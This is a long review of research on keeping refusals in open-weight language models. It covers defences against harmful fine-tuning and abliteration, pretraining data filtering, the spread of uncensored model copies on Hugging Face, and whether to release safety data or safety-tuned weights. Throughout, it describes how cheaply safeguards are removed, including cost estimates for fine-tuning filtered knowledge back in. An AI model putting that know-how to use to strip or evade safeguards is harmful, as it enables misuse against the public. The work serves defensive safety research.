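ART has side effects too. In its developers' own tests on Gemma 3 1B, it cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11%. ReFAT, the most similar method with an outside test, also simulates the removal of refusal during training. It performed no better than the other defences in TamperBench. However, the nine attacks in that comparison did not include abliteration, so outsiders have not yet tested ReFAT against the attack it was built to resist.

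### Protecting against small accidental changes

Some defences have a more modest aim. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, try to protect refusals from quantization and other small changes that nobody directs at safety. After ordinary safety training, they add random noise v to the weights, then subtract the same noise, and compare the safety loss f in the two cases. They estimate the gradient as

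g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β

where β scales the noise. If adding the noise makes the model less safe than subtracting it does, the update moves the weights away from v. Repeating this with fresh noise should lead to weights where a small change in any direction does little harm. To save time, the researchers update only the layers where noise and quantization weaken safety most.

They report that a few of these steps improve robustness without undoing the safety training, and prove that even one step should help on average. The proof assumes that ordinary safety training has fully converged, which real training only approximates. The method suits quantization because a rounding error acts much like a single random draw. It should help less against harmful fine-tuning, which pushes the weights in a chosen direction for as long as the attacker wants.

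### Why durability claims differ so much

Researchers who develop defences often report that these resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other groups attack them, even the best defences last only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. A gap this large can arise without anyone cheating.

One reason is that steps differ in how far they move the weights, depending on the learning rate and the training examples. A defence that survives 1,000 small steps might not survive 100 large ones, which can move the weights just as far.

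Who chooses the attack matters even more. A developer tends to test a defence against attacks like those it was designed to resist, whereas an outsider looks for an attack that breaks it. Kuo and colleagues note that earlier studies, including *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), had broken such defences with simple variations in fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues' results show how testing a defence only against a weak attack can lead to the wrong conclusion about open release. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack on Qwen3-8B that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version of the defence they tried scored at least 0.82.

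The original papers on TAR, Vaccine, circuit breakers and LAT measured both safety and ability in different ways, so their claims were not comparable. To allow comparison, TamperBench rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three 8B models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven left the average harmfulness score under harmful attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Rebuilt TAR lowered that score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet harmfulness after an attack still averaged at least 0.70.

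This comparison could be slightly unfair to the defences because it used the default settings from their papers, and better settings might exist for each model. When Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, tuning usually reduced the loss of ability and helped against the weak attack, but not against the strong one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these methods try to keep a model from using knowledge it still has. A developer can instead filter the pretraining data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes far more data than training it to comply.

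O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without a filter for text related to biological threats. The filter uses a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, which a classifier then examines more closely. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as earlier defences added after pretraining had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues say filtering took under 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but add that it also removed many harmless documents.

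Removing knowledge after pretraining, known as unlearning, has been much less durable than filtering the pretraining data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back supposedly unlearned knowledge. It calls filtering one of the most durable defences available. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. These endorsements are not independent confirmation, because Stephen Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, was a lead writer of the *Singapore Consensus* and gave feedback on the framework.

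The main counterexample is gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests as evidence that the filter was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on how a developer implements the filter. This is hard to check because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

Even a good filter has limits:

- **It can't block knowledge that arrives later.** A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a web search. The OpenAI team that tried to make gpt-oss dangerous in biology trained it to use a browser, which would get around some of what a filter removes.
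- **It works for some subjects and not others.** Casper and colleagues find good evidence for filtering out whole scientific fields, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity.
- **Larger models may need more of it.** A model that learns efficiently could pick up a subject from the few documents that slip through, and nobody knows how much stricter the filter would have to be.
- **It doesn't teach refusal.** A model that knows nothing about pathogens can still write a convincing threat or a fraudulent email once someone has removed its refusals.

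Filtering is also available only to whoever pretrains the model, so a group that adds a safety fine-tune to someone else's model cannot use it.

### Moonshot's filter for hacking skills

Filtering training data is hard for computer security because the skills needed to attack software overlap with ordinary programming. Moonshot tried it for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company said in a statement that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). It removed cyber-related data from training but kept general coding tasks.

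K3.1 Pro starts from the finished weights of Kimi K3, so the filtering came after pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot removed the data from mid-training and reinforcement learning. According to Maier's summary of the announcement, the company had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this later training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

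Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the filter, using its own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash 85.7%. Later training raised the score above Kimi K3's by 57.2 points without the filter and 47.7 points with it, so the filter prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The rest presumably came from general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

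Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers make. But it ran the test itself, and the result doesn't show how durable the reduction is. Moonshot released the weights on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and since then anyone with enough hardware has been able to train the missing material back in. That would probably take much less effort than teaching biology to one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, because K3.1 Pro already has most of the skill.

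### Have these defences been tried on reasoning models?

There is very little direct evidence on reasoning models. The closest test of TAR and similar defences is TamperBench's, on Qwen3-8B, which can write reasoning traces. None of the seven defences tested on that model withstood the full set of attacks. Kuo and colleagues used chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. No one appears to have added any of these defences to a STAR-1, SafeChain or RealSafe-R1 model and then tampered with it.

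The two large reasoning models with filtered training data, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3.1 Pro, provide a little more evidence about filtering. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous, but the model stayed below the company's threshold for high biological risk. The closed model o3 also stayed below that threshold, so the filter may not be the reason.

Applying TAR to reasoning models would take a lot of computing. Kuo and colleagues trained it for 750 rounds with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps in each, or 3,000 to 12,000 extra steps in total. If reasoning traces made every example ten times longer, those steps would take at least ten times as much computing. A bigger worry is that a defence that lowers the score on a knowledge test by 20 points could do even more damage to long chains of reasoning. Filtering may protect less well in a model that reasons well, because the model may also be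 better at using dangerous information that someone gives it.

### What resistance buys

Removing the refusals from a small open model costs tens of dollars in computing. A defence that made this ten times more expensive would be a technical achievement, but the attacker would still pay only a few hundred dollars. Even a hundredfold increase would raise the price to only a few thousand, which a criminal group or a determined hobbyist could afford.

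Filtering is also cheap to undo if one counts only the computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model of 6.9 billion parameters for ten thousand steps, on 300 million tokens in total, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A modern data-centre graphics card running at 40% of its peak speed would need around nine hours, which would cost $18 to $36 at the rental prices used earlier.

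The attack is difficult because the attacker has to find 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. By comparison, 51 examples were enough to remove refusals from Llama 3 models. Someone who could collect and judge a specialist library on biological threats may already have much of the expertise that the model lacks. Filtering therefore protects best against novices, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most.

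Resistant refusals are easier to justify as protection against accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer conversations, a few of them harmful, is doing something close to the weak attack that Booster withstood on Qwen3-8B. It isn't trying to remove the refusals, so it won't try forty different settings until they disappear. A defence that holds for a few hundred steps could be worth having for that company if it barely reduces the model's ability, but TAR in its current form reduces it too much.

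When assessing deliberate misuse, it is safer to assume that the model's refusals will be gone. Tse and colleagues make this assumption in their framework, which recommends full open release only if the risk would be acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as the original model.

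## What happens to open weights after release?

After a developer releases a model's weights, other people compress, retrain and re-upload them, and the developer has little control over which version spreads. Thousands of versions with safeguards removed are in circulation, while the safety-tuned versions of DeepSeek's models get very few downloads.

### What people do with released models

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's records of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Annotators recorded how 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads, were made. The table shows the percentage of downloads that were of models made with each technique. Merging means combining the weights of two or more models.

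| Technique | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| LoRA and similar fine-tuning | 0.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Merging | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The categories can overlap and the table leaves out full fine-tuning, so the remainder does not equal the share of unmodified original models. The sample also includes image, speech and classification models, and text generators accounted for only about a fifth of downloads in 2025.

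Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' work accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. Someone who downloads a repackaged model may be running a version whose refusals nobody has tested, which matters because 4-bit quantization can weaken refusals unpredictably.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from. Merges were much rarer, and quantized copies seldom had descendants. In one family, an IBM Granite model had 13 quantized copies and 5 fine-tunes as direct descendants. Only two of the fine-tunes led to further models, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

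Their counts imply that about 21% of fine-tunes (40,922 of 191,072) started from a model that was itself a fine-tune. The share that built on an outside group's work is probably lower, because some developers list their own chat models as fine-tunes of a base model. Most fine-tunes therefore don't start from an outside group's safety-tuned model.

A derivative model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' descriptions contain wording that marks them as automatically generated. Someone using a third-generation model may therefore be unable to find out what safety training its ancestors had.

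### What download counts leave out

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models. Total downloads of these models rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. The report counts any request for a model's files as a download, so bots, automated software tests and repeated requests inflate the total, especially for small models. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as only one download. Copies that cloud providers keep for their customers, and downloads from other sites, may not count.

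Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. For some analyses they also exclude models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. Their total of 2.2 billion therefore measures something quite different from Lambert and Brand's similar total. Even after these adjustments, they call downloads "at best proxies for real usage".

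A download count also can't show what someone did with the model. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff, or a criminal who abliterates one at home, has no reason to upload the result. Studies of Hugging Face cover only the modified models that people chose to publish.

### Models with their safeguards removed

The most detailed count of deliberately modified models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 known producers had uploaded. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% of them as false matches. For January 2024 to early March 2026, this left:

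- 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had removed
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets that GPT-5 classified as malicious.

Before November 2025, removing a model's safeguards took some knowledge of its internals, and people published about 89 new original models with safeguards removed each month. New software then automated the process. Over the following four and a half months, people published about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

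Automation probably doesn't explain the whole rise. 10a Labs attributes 54% of new originals in early 2026 to the automated process. Of 338 a month, that leaves about 155 made in other ways, still well above 89. Some of those may be automated too, since many uploaders don't say which method they used. But interest in open models was also growing quickly at the time.

The count is approximate because nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand and the researchers counted uploads, which can include the same weights more than once. They also did not test whether the models had stopped refusing. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 uploads of modified models in 2025. According to 10a Labs, it found that such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so some "uncensored" models still refuse quite often.

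*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found over 11,000 uncensored models, using software trained to recognise them from their links to other models and datasets. That is close to the 12,182 in the 10a Labs census, which includes copies and merges, even though the 11,000 were counted before production surged. The census may therefore have missed many models that aren't labelled as uncensored.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that run or recommend these models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group by function, at 37%. New applications became much more common from mid-2025, before the surge in new models, as compressed copies became easier to install. Convenience seems to have affected use more than the number of available models did.

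### Why copies outlast the original

The person who removes a model's safeguards and the person who spreads the modified model are usually different people. Only 24% of producers in the census also made compressed copies. More often, someone else downloads the modified model, quantizes it and uploads the result from another account, and others may copy it again to other sites. Each copy works independently, so deleting the first modified model doesn't affect the copies.

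One account in the census had published 936 compressed copies. The account disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but the company reports that other copies of those models remain available. Similarly, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded over 5,000 image models to Hugging Face in 2025 after another site had banned them.

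10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce availability. This is convincing for popular models but less so for obscure ones. Originals have an average of 2.4 copies, but one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine each. The other originals average 1.9, and some presumably have none. If a platform deleted a model with no copies soon after it appeared, the model might well no longer be publicly available.

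The copying is also concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. A platform that acted against those accounts would affect far more models than one that pursued individual producers. The effect might not last, though, because quantizing a model is easy and someone else could take over.

### How platforms apply their rules

Hugging Face's rules depend largely on what a model is for. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company prohibits content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that has simply stopped refusing harmful requests may not fit either description, even if it would help with both.

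Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. In early October, the company took down a modified version of the open model GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, another modified GLM-5.3 from the same creator, with a less explicit name, was still available, as were other people's models advertised for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

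If the company removes models based on their advertised purpose, a creator can satisfy the rules by rewriting the description without changing the weights. But models with equally explicit descriptions stayed up, so the company may just be enforcing its rules inconsistently.

The number of uploads makes consistent enforcement difficult. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics, up from 1.88 million the previous summer in Longpre and colleagues' data, an increase of roughly 3,000 a day. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, users can report a model, which opens a public discussion. The company can then remove the model or suspend the account, and ConductAtlas notes that the uploader can contest the decision.

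Public attention doesn't guarantee quick action either. The image models were still up more than a week after 404 Media reported on them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Those models were a much clearer case for removal than a chat model that no longer refuses.

GitHub addresses material with both defensive and offensive uses more explicitly. Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, GitHub makes restrictions on such material temporary where feasible and recommends that authors describe any potential harm in a disclaimer.

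There is a reasonable case for stricter removal of these models from hosting platforms. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone a finished model is different. Automation has weakened this argument by making safeguards much easier for beginners to remove. Stricter removal of models would also affect people with legitimate uses, such as the Swiss court that needed summaries of violent crimes. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host these models.

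### What government testers found

UK AISI and the US CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, before the weights were released. They had not modified the model, so their finding that it assisted with offensive cyber work applies to its original safeguards and doesn't show how well those survive modification. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

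A licence is weak protection once other people upload their own versions of a model. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives listed a different licence from their parent in 15% of cases. The changes tended towards more permissive terms, sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence.

The American institute, CAISI (2026), was more direct about safeguards after release in its assessment of GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the developer of GLM-5.3. It found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open models it had evaluated, but warned that, however robust they are, "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted". The warning is general and does not come from a tampering test, but the research on harmful fine-tuning and abliteration supports it.

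How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The British institute expects the gap to matter less over time. It warned that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before current frontier cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

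Anthropic tested modified weights more directly in September. Stokel-Walker reports that the company found GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions were removed.

### Few people download the safer versions

The table shows how many times the RealSafe-R1 models were downloaded over roughly a month. This gives some idea of how many people choose a safer version when one is available.

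| Model | Downloads | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (original) | 304,400 | July 2026 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | 349 | August 2026 |
| RealSafe-R1-8B | 23 | April 2025 |
| RealSafe-R1-14B | 13 | April 2025 |

The figure for the original comes from DEV.co's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B* listing, and the others from the model pages of RealSafe-R1-7B, RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* and RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-14B*. The original 7B model had about 870 times as many downloads as its safer version. Automated requests probably inflate that ratio but are unlikely to account for it. Even if 99% of the original's downloads were automated and none of RealSafe's were, the original would still have almost nine times as many non-automated downloads. The 2025 figures date from soon after release, so they are weak evidence of long-term use.

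RealSafe-R1-7B often refuses harmless requests. Users may notice this, but the model page gives no figures for it. The page does report that coding accuracy fell from 38.2% to 34.7%, while mathematics and science scores stayed roughly the same.

Convenience may matter too, because a safer model that few people repackage will be harder to find and run. A Hugging Face model page from July 2026 lists 185 quantized copies of the original 7B model, while RealSafe-R1-14B had one in April 2025, though these figures cover different models and dates. Every copy of the original also keeps its weak refusals, however many safer versions exist.

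A modified model can find a large audience even when it comes from someone other than the original developer. In June 2026, Hugging Face's model list showed 437,000 downloads for one 8B model with its safeguards removed. That model belongs to a newer and more popular family than RealSafe-R1's, so comparing their downloads doesn't prove that users prefer less safety.

Safety training does not necessarily deter users. Lambert and Brand found that adoption of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, despite its reliable refusals, was roughly 17 to 20 times their baseline for models of its size. It had the advantage of being OpenAI's own release, so people who wanted the model got its safety training without looking for a safer copy.

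## Is it better to release safety datasets or safety-tuned weights?

Safety-tuned weights are more useful to people who run or quantize a model, while a safety dataset can be more useful to people who fine-tune it. A group that can publish both should do so, because each covers some of the other's weaknesses and the second takes little extra work once the first exists, though neither stops someone who wants to remove the refusals.

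### Four kinds of user

People who run a model as released get the full benefit of safety-tuned weights and none from a dataset, because they don't train anything. But they benefit only if they choose the safer copy, and hardly anyone chose RealSafe-R1.

People who quantize a model also depend mainly on the weights. Refusals usually survive at 8 bits, but 4-bit results are unpredictable. Safety data could help repair a damaged copy, but someone compressing a model to fit on a laptop is unlikely to set up a training run. It would be more practical for the group that made the safer model to quantize it, test the copies and publish the ones that still refuse. That would also make the safer model easier to find and run.

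A dataset can help most when people fine-tune a model for harmless work. They are already training the model, so adding safety examples takes little effort, and they may not realise how much they need them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold did much more damage to safety but usually improved accuracy on the task, so a company that chooses its settings for accuracy alone will tend to pick the more damaging ones.

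People who want the refusals gone can remove them from a small model for between one dollar and a few tens of dollars. They don't need to if an outside group did the safety fine-tuning, because the developer's original model is still available. They can also ignore a safety dataset, which gives them little help if its answers really are refusals. For instance, STAR-1's harmful requests all came from existing datasets.

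### Mixing safety data into later training

The most relevant experiment for reasoning models needed very little safety data. The reasoning model s1.1-7B answers 80% of harmful requests, while the Qwen chat model it came from answers under 5%. Yong and Bach repeated the reasoning training on the Qwen model, adding 50 examples from STAR-1 to the original 1,000. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests, and its mathematics and science scores held up.

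Both versions started from the same safe weights, so the 50 examples account for the difference. However, the safety data was there from the start, so it prevented a loss of safety rather than repairing one. STAR-1 added its safety data after reasoning training and used all 1,000 examples. Fifty might not be enough to repair a finished model.

For chat models, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tried to get round the fact that developers rarely publish their safety data. They had each model write its own substitute:

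1. The model generates safety-related requests and answers them.
2. Filters remove requests that are repetitive, garbled or off topic. A separate safety classifier then finds the unsafe answers, and the researchers replace these with safe ones.
3. The resulting examples make up 10% of the data for the next fine-tune.

They compared this with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, also at 10%. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after fine-tuning, averaged over five harmless tasks.

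| Safety data mixed in | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 45.5 |
| Aegis | 2.5 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| BeaverTails | 14.0 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Written by the model itself | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| The developer's original data | 0.6 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

For Llama 3, nearly all of the benefit came from correcting the model's own mistakes. When the researchers discarded the unsafe answers instead of replacing them, the share of harmful responses was still 5.0%. More safety data did not always help. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 0.9% of one set of jailbreaks with 10% safety data and 8.1% with 30%. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a point, although Mistral lost nine points on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

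A fine-tuner who has safe weights can use them to generate safety data, which weakens the case for publishing the original data. OLMo2 is the only model in the study whose original safety data is public, and the generated data worked at least as well on it. But OLMo2 had lost little safety to begin with, so we can't tell from this result which kind of data is better. Generating data also takes more work than downloading it.

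### Methods that use the old model as a guide

Fine-tuners can also use the safety-tuned model as a reference during later training. *Unforgotten Safety* tests several ways of doing this on a Llama-2-7B model first trained on 10,000 safety examples. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was 66.0%.

The method with the best overall results, dark experience replay, brought this down to 0.5%. It stores a few hundred safety examples together with the raw scores z that the safety-tuned model gives to each possible next token. Later training then minimises

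L = task loss + λ × average of |f(x) − z|²

where f(x) is the new model's scores on a stored example and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. Accuracy in mathematics was 22.0%, against 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. In a harder test, where a tenth of the user's data was harmful, the attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50.

This method needs both the dataset and the safety-tuned weights. Another, learning without forgetting, needs only the weights. It keeps the new model's activations on the user's own data close to those of the safety-tuned model. After training on GSM8K, the attack success rate was 2.7%, though mathematics accuracy fell to 20.4%. In the harder test, its rate of needless refusals was 3.0%, compared with 14.4% for replay. But when harmful examples made up a fifth of the user's data, its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, compared with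 3.5% for replay. A company that knows its data is clean could reasonably choose learning without forgetting, but one that trains on unchecked customer conversations would be safer with replay.

### Restoring safety can be as cheap as removing it

One pass over 1,000 safety examples of 1,000 tokens each takes very little computing. At six operations per parameter per token, a 7B model needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

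A graphics card doing 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 3.5 minutes, which would cost 12 to 23 cents at the rental prices used earlier. Real runs take longer. The STAR-1 fine-tune took about a hundred times as long, probably because it made repeated passes over the data and its hardware was partly idle, but it would still cost under $25.

Training a model to refuse takes the same computation as training it to comply. The amount of data may not matter much either. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety at One Shot* that one safety example fully restored the safety of fine-tuned models, regardless of how many harmful examples had been used in the fine-tuning. All five models they tested had received safety training before the harmful fine-tuning, so the example probably restored behaviour the models had already learned. One example might not be enough to teach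 that behaviour to a model without earlier safety training.

With costs this low, a model's refusals depend mostly on what the user wants. The remaining difference is that safety data takes much more work to prepare. Publishing a safety dataset saves everyone else that work, which is a good reason to publish one even if only some fine-tuners use it.

### Moving safety from one model to another

Safety-tuned weights can also help people who have already fine-tuned a different copy of the model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, extract a "safety vector", the part of a safe model's weights associated with safe behaviour. They then add it to a fine-tuned model with the same architecture:

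repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + scale × safety vector

The scale varies across the model to limit interference with what the model learned in fine-tuning. The method doesn't require the fine-tuning data, but it does require the weights of a safe model, so a safety dataset alone is not enough.

On three Llama 3 models that other developers had fine-tuned, the share of unsafe responses fell from 80.2% to 4.6% for the coding model, from 47.1% to 1.8% for the mathematics model and from 8.3% to 0.9% for the medical model. Scores on the models' own tasks fell by less than three points.

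Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a reasoning model, a version of the 7B distilled R1 model further trained in Japanese. The original distilled model gave unsafe responses to 28.5% of 200 dangerous questions. That rate rose to 62.8% after the Japanese training and fell to 12.0% after the repair. The repair barely changed the model's scores on two Japanese tests. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one small set of questions.

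The repair took 395 seconds, compared with 9,210 for safety fine-tuning with LoRA and 18,112 for full fine-tuning. This comparison somewhat overstates the repair's speed advantage, since the fine-tunes made six passes over 20,000 examples and the results above suggest that far fewer might be enough.

Simpler ways of combining models were unreliable. Just adding a safety vector raised the medical model's unsafe responses from 8.3% to 23.3%. Three other methods left a Qwen coding model unable to solve any test problems. A fine-tuner who combines models in these ways therefore has to test both safety and ability afterwards.

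### When data adds more than weights

For people who fine-tune harmlessly, a simple rule can help decide between the two releases. Data adds more than weights when

u × r > s

where u is the share of these people who use the data, r is the share of the safety gain that it restores for them, and s is the share that survives in the weights without it. Suppose the data restores 90% of the gain and 30% survives in the weights. Then data adds more if over a third of fine-tuners use it (0.30/0.90). If only a tenth do, the data preserves 9% of the gain on average and the weights preserve 30%. With both releases the average is 36%, because the tenth who use the data keep 90% and the rest still keep 30%.

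*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* provides data for this comparison from an experiment on chat models. The experiment used several versions of Llama-2-7B with different amounts of safety training. Each was then fine-tuned on everyday instructions (the Alpaca dataset) or summaries of chat conversations (SAMSum), sometimes with safety examples making up 3% of the data. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after fine-tuning. For comparison, a model with no safety training gave harmful responses 63.3% of the time before either fine-tune.

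| Safety training before | Safety data mixed in | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 examples (average of three versions) | No | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| About 7,700 examples | No | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| None | Yes | 31.7 | 17.7 |
| About 7,700 examples | Yes | 21.7 | 2.7 |

Compared with having no safety measures, the larger safety fine-tune still lowered the rate of harmful responses by 23 percentage points after further fine-tuning on Alpaca and by 26 points after SAMSum. Mixing safety data into the fine-tuning data lowered it by 24 and 38 points, respectively. For a released dataset to reduce harmful responses as much as released weights, 97% of people doing Alpaca-style fine-tuning would therefore have to use it, or 68% of those doing SAMSum-style fine-tuning. The smaller safety fine-tune left a benefit of only about 5 points, so matching it would require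 23% and 14% of them to use the data.

The choice therefore depends heavily on the size of the safety fine-tune. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, which suggests that its benefits might wear off quickly and that publishing the data was sensible. But the comparison is loose, because its examples contain reasoning traces and were used to train a different kind of model. The test also appears to have only 300 requests, so its sampling error is 5 or 6 points either way. The 5-point benefits are about as large as that error, although averaging three versions makes them a little more reliable.

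Yong and Bach's results on reasoning training support the same conclusion. At most 21% of the Qwen model's safety survived the training, but including 50 safety examples preserved nearly all of it. Releasing safety data would preserve more safety than releasing safety-tuned weights if about a fifth of the people doing this kind of training used the data.

The rule assumes that every fine-tuner starts from the safety-tuned weights. This is realistic for a developer that builds safety into its main release, but not for an outside group releasing a separate, safer copy. If only 5% of fine-tuners choose that copy and 30% of its safety survives, the weights preserve 1.5% of the possible gain across all fine-tuners. Data that restores 90% of the safety would achieve 1.8% if 2% of fine-tuners used it.

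### What can go wrong with a safety dataset

The biggest unknown is how many people add safety data when they fine-tune a model for other purposes, which nobody appears to have measured. Download counts aren't a good estimate, since most downloads of a safety dataset could come from researchers who never release a model. A group could raise the number by building the data into popular fine-tuning software and including it unless users opt out.

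A bad safety dataset can also make a model much less safe than using none, and a user who trusts the label could easily choose one. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added one randomly chosen BeaverTails example for every 100 harmless training examples, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 59.2% of the time on average, compared with 20.2% with no safety data. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, and *Unforgotten Safety* even took its harmful training examples from it.

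Choosing examples carefully solves much of this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give each example the score

score = R(dataset's answer) − R(model's own answer)

where R measures how closely the model's activations resemble those for a refusal. High scores go to requests that the dataset refuses but the model would answer. Adding the same number of BeaverTails examples, but choosing those with the highest scores, lowered the attack success rate to 13.7%. With Aegis, a cleaner dataset, randomly chosen examples were enough to reach 7.5%, and selection lowered it to 4.3%. Publishers can spare users most of this work by checking the answers before release.

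The problem was more with BeaverTails' answers than with its requests. The Llama-2 versions in the table above also learned to refuse from BeaverTails requests, but those requests were paired with answers from Meta's safety-trained chat model. The largest safety fine-tune lowered harmful responses from 63.3% to 3.3%.

Safety data also tends to make models refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on the safest mixtures generally refused more of them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that training on STAR-1 raised the 7B distilled model's rate of needless refusals from 1.6% to 36.4%. After this training, the model refused every harmful request stated outright but was less reliable when it had to infer the harmful aim from fragments of a long text.

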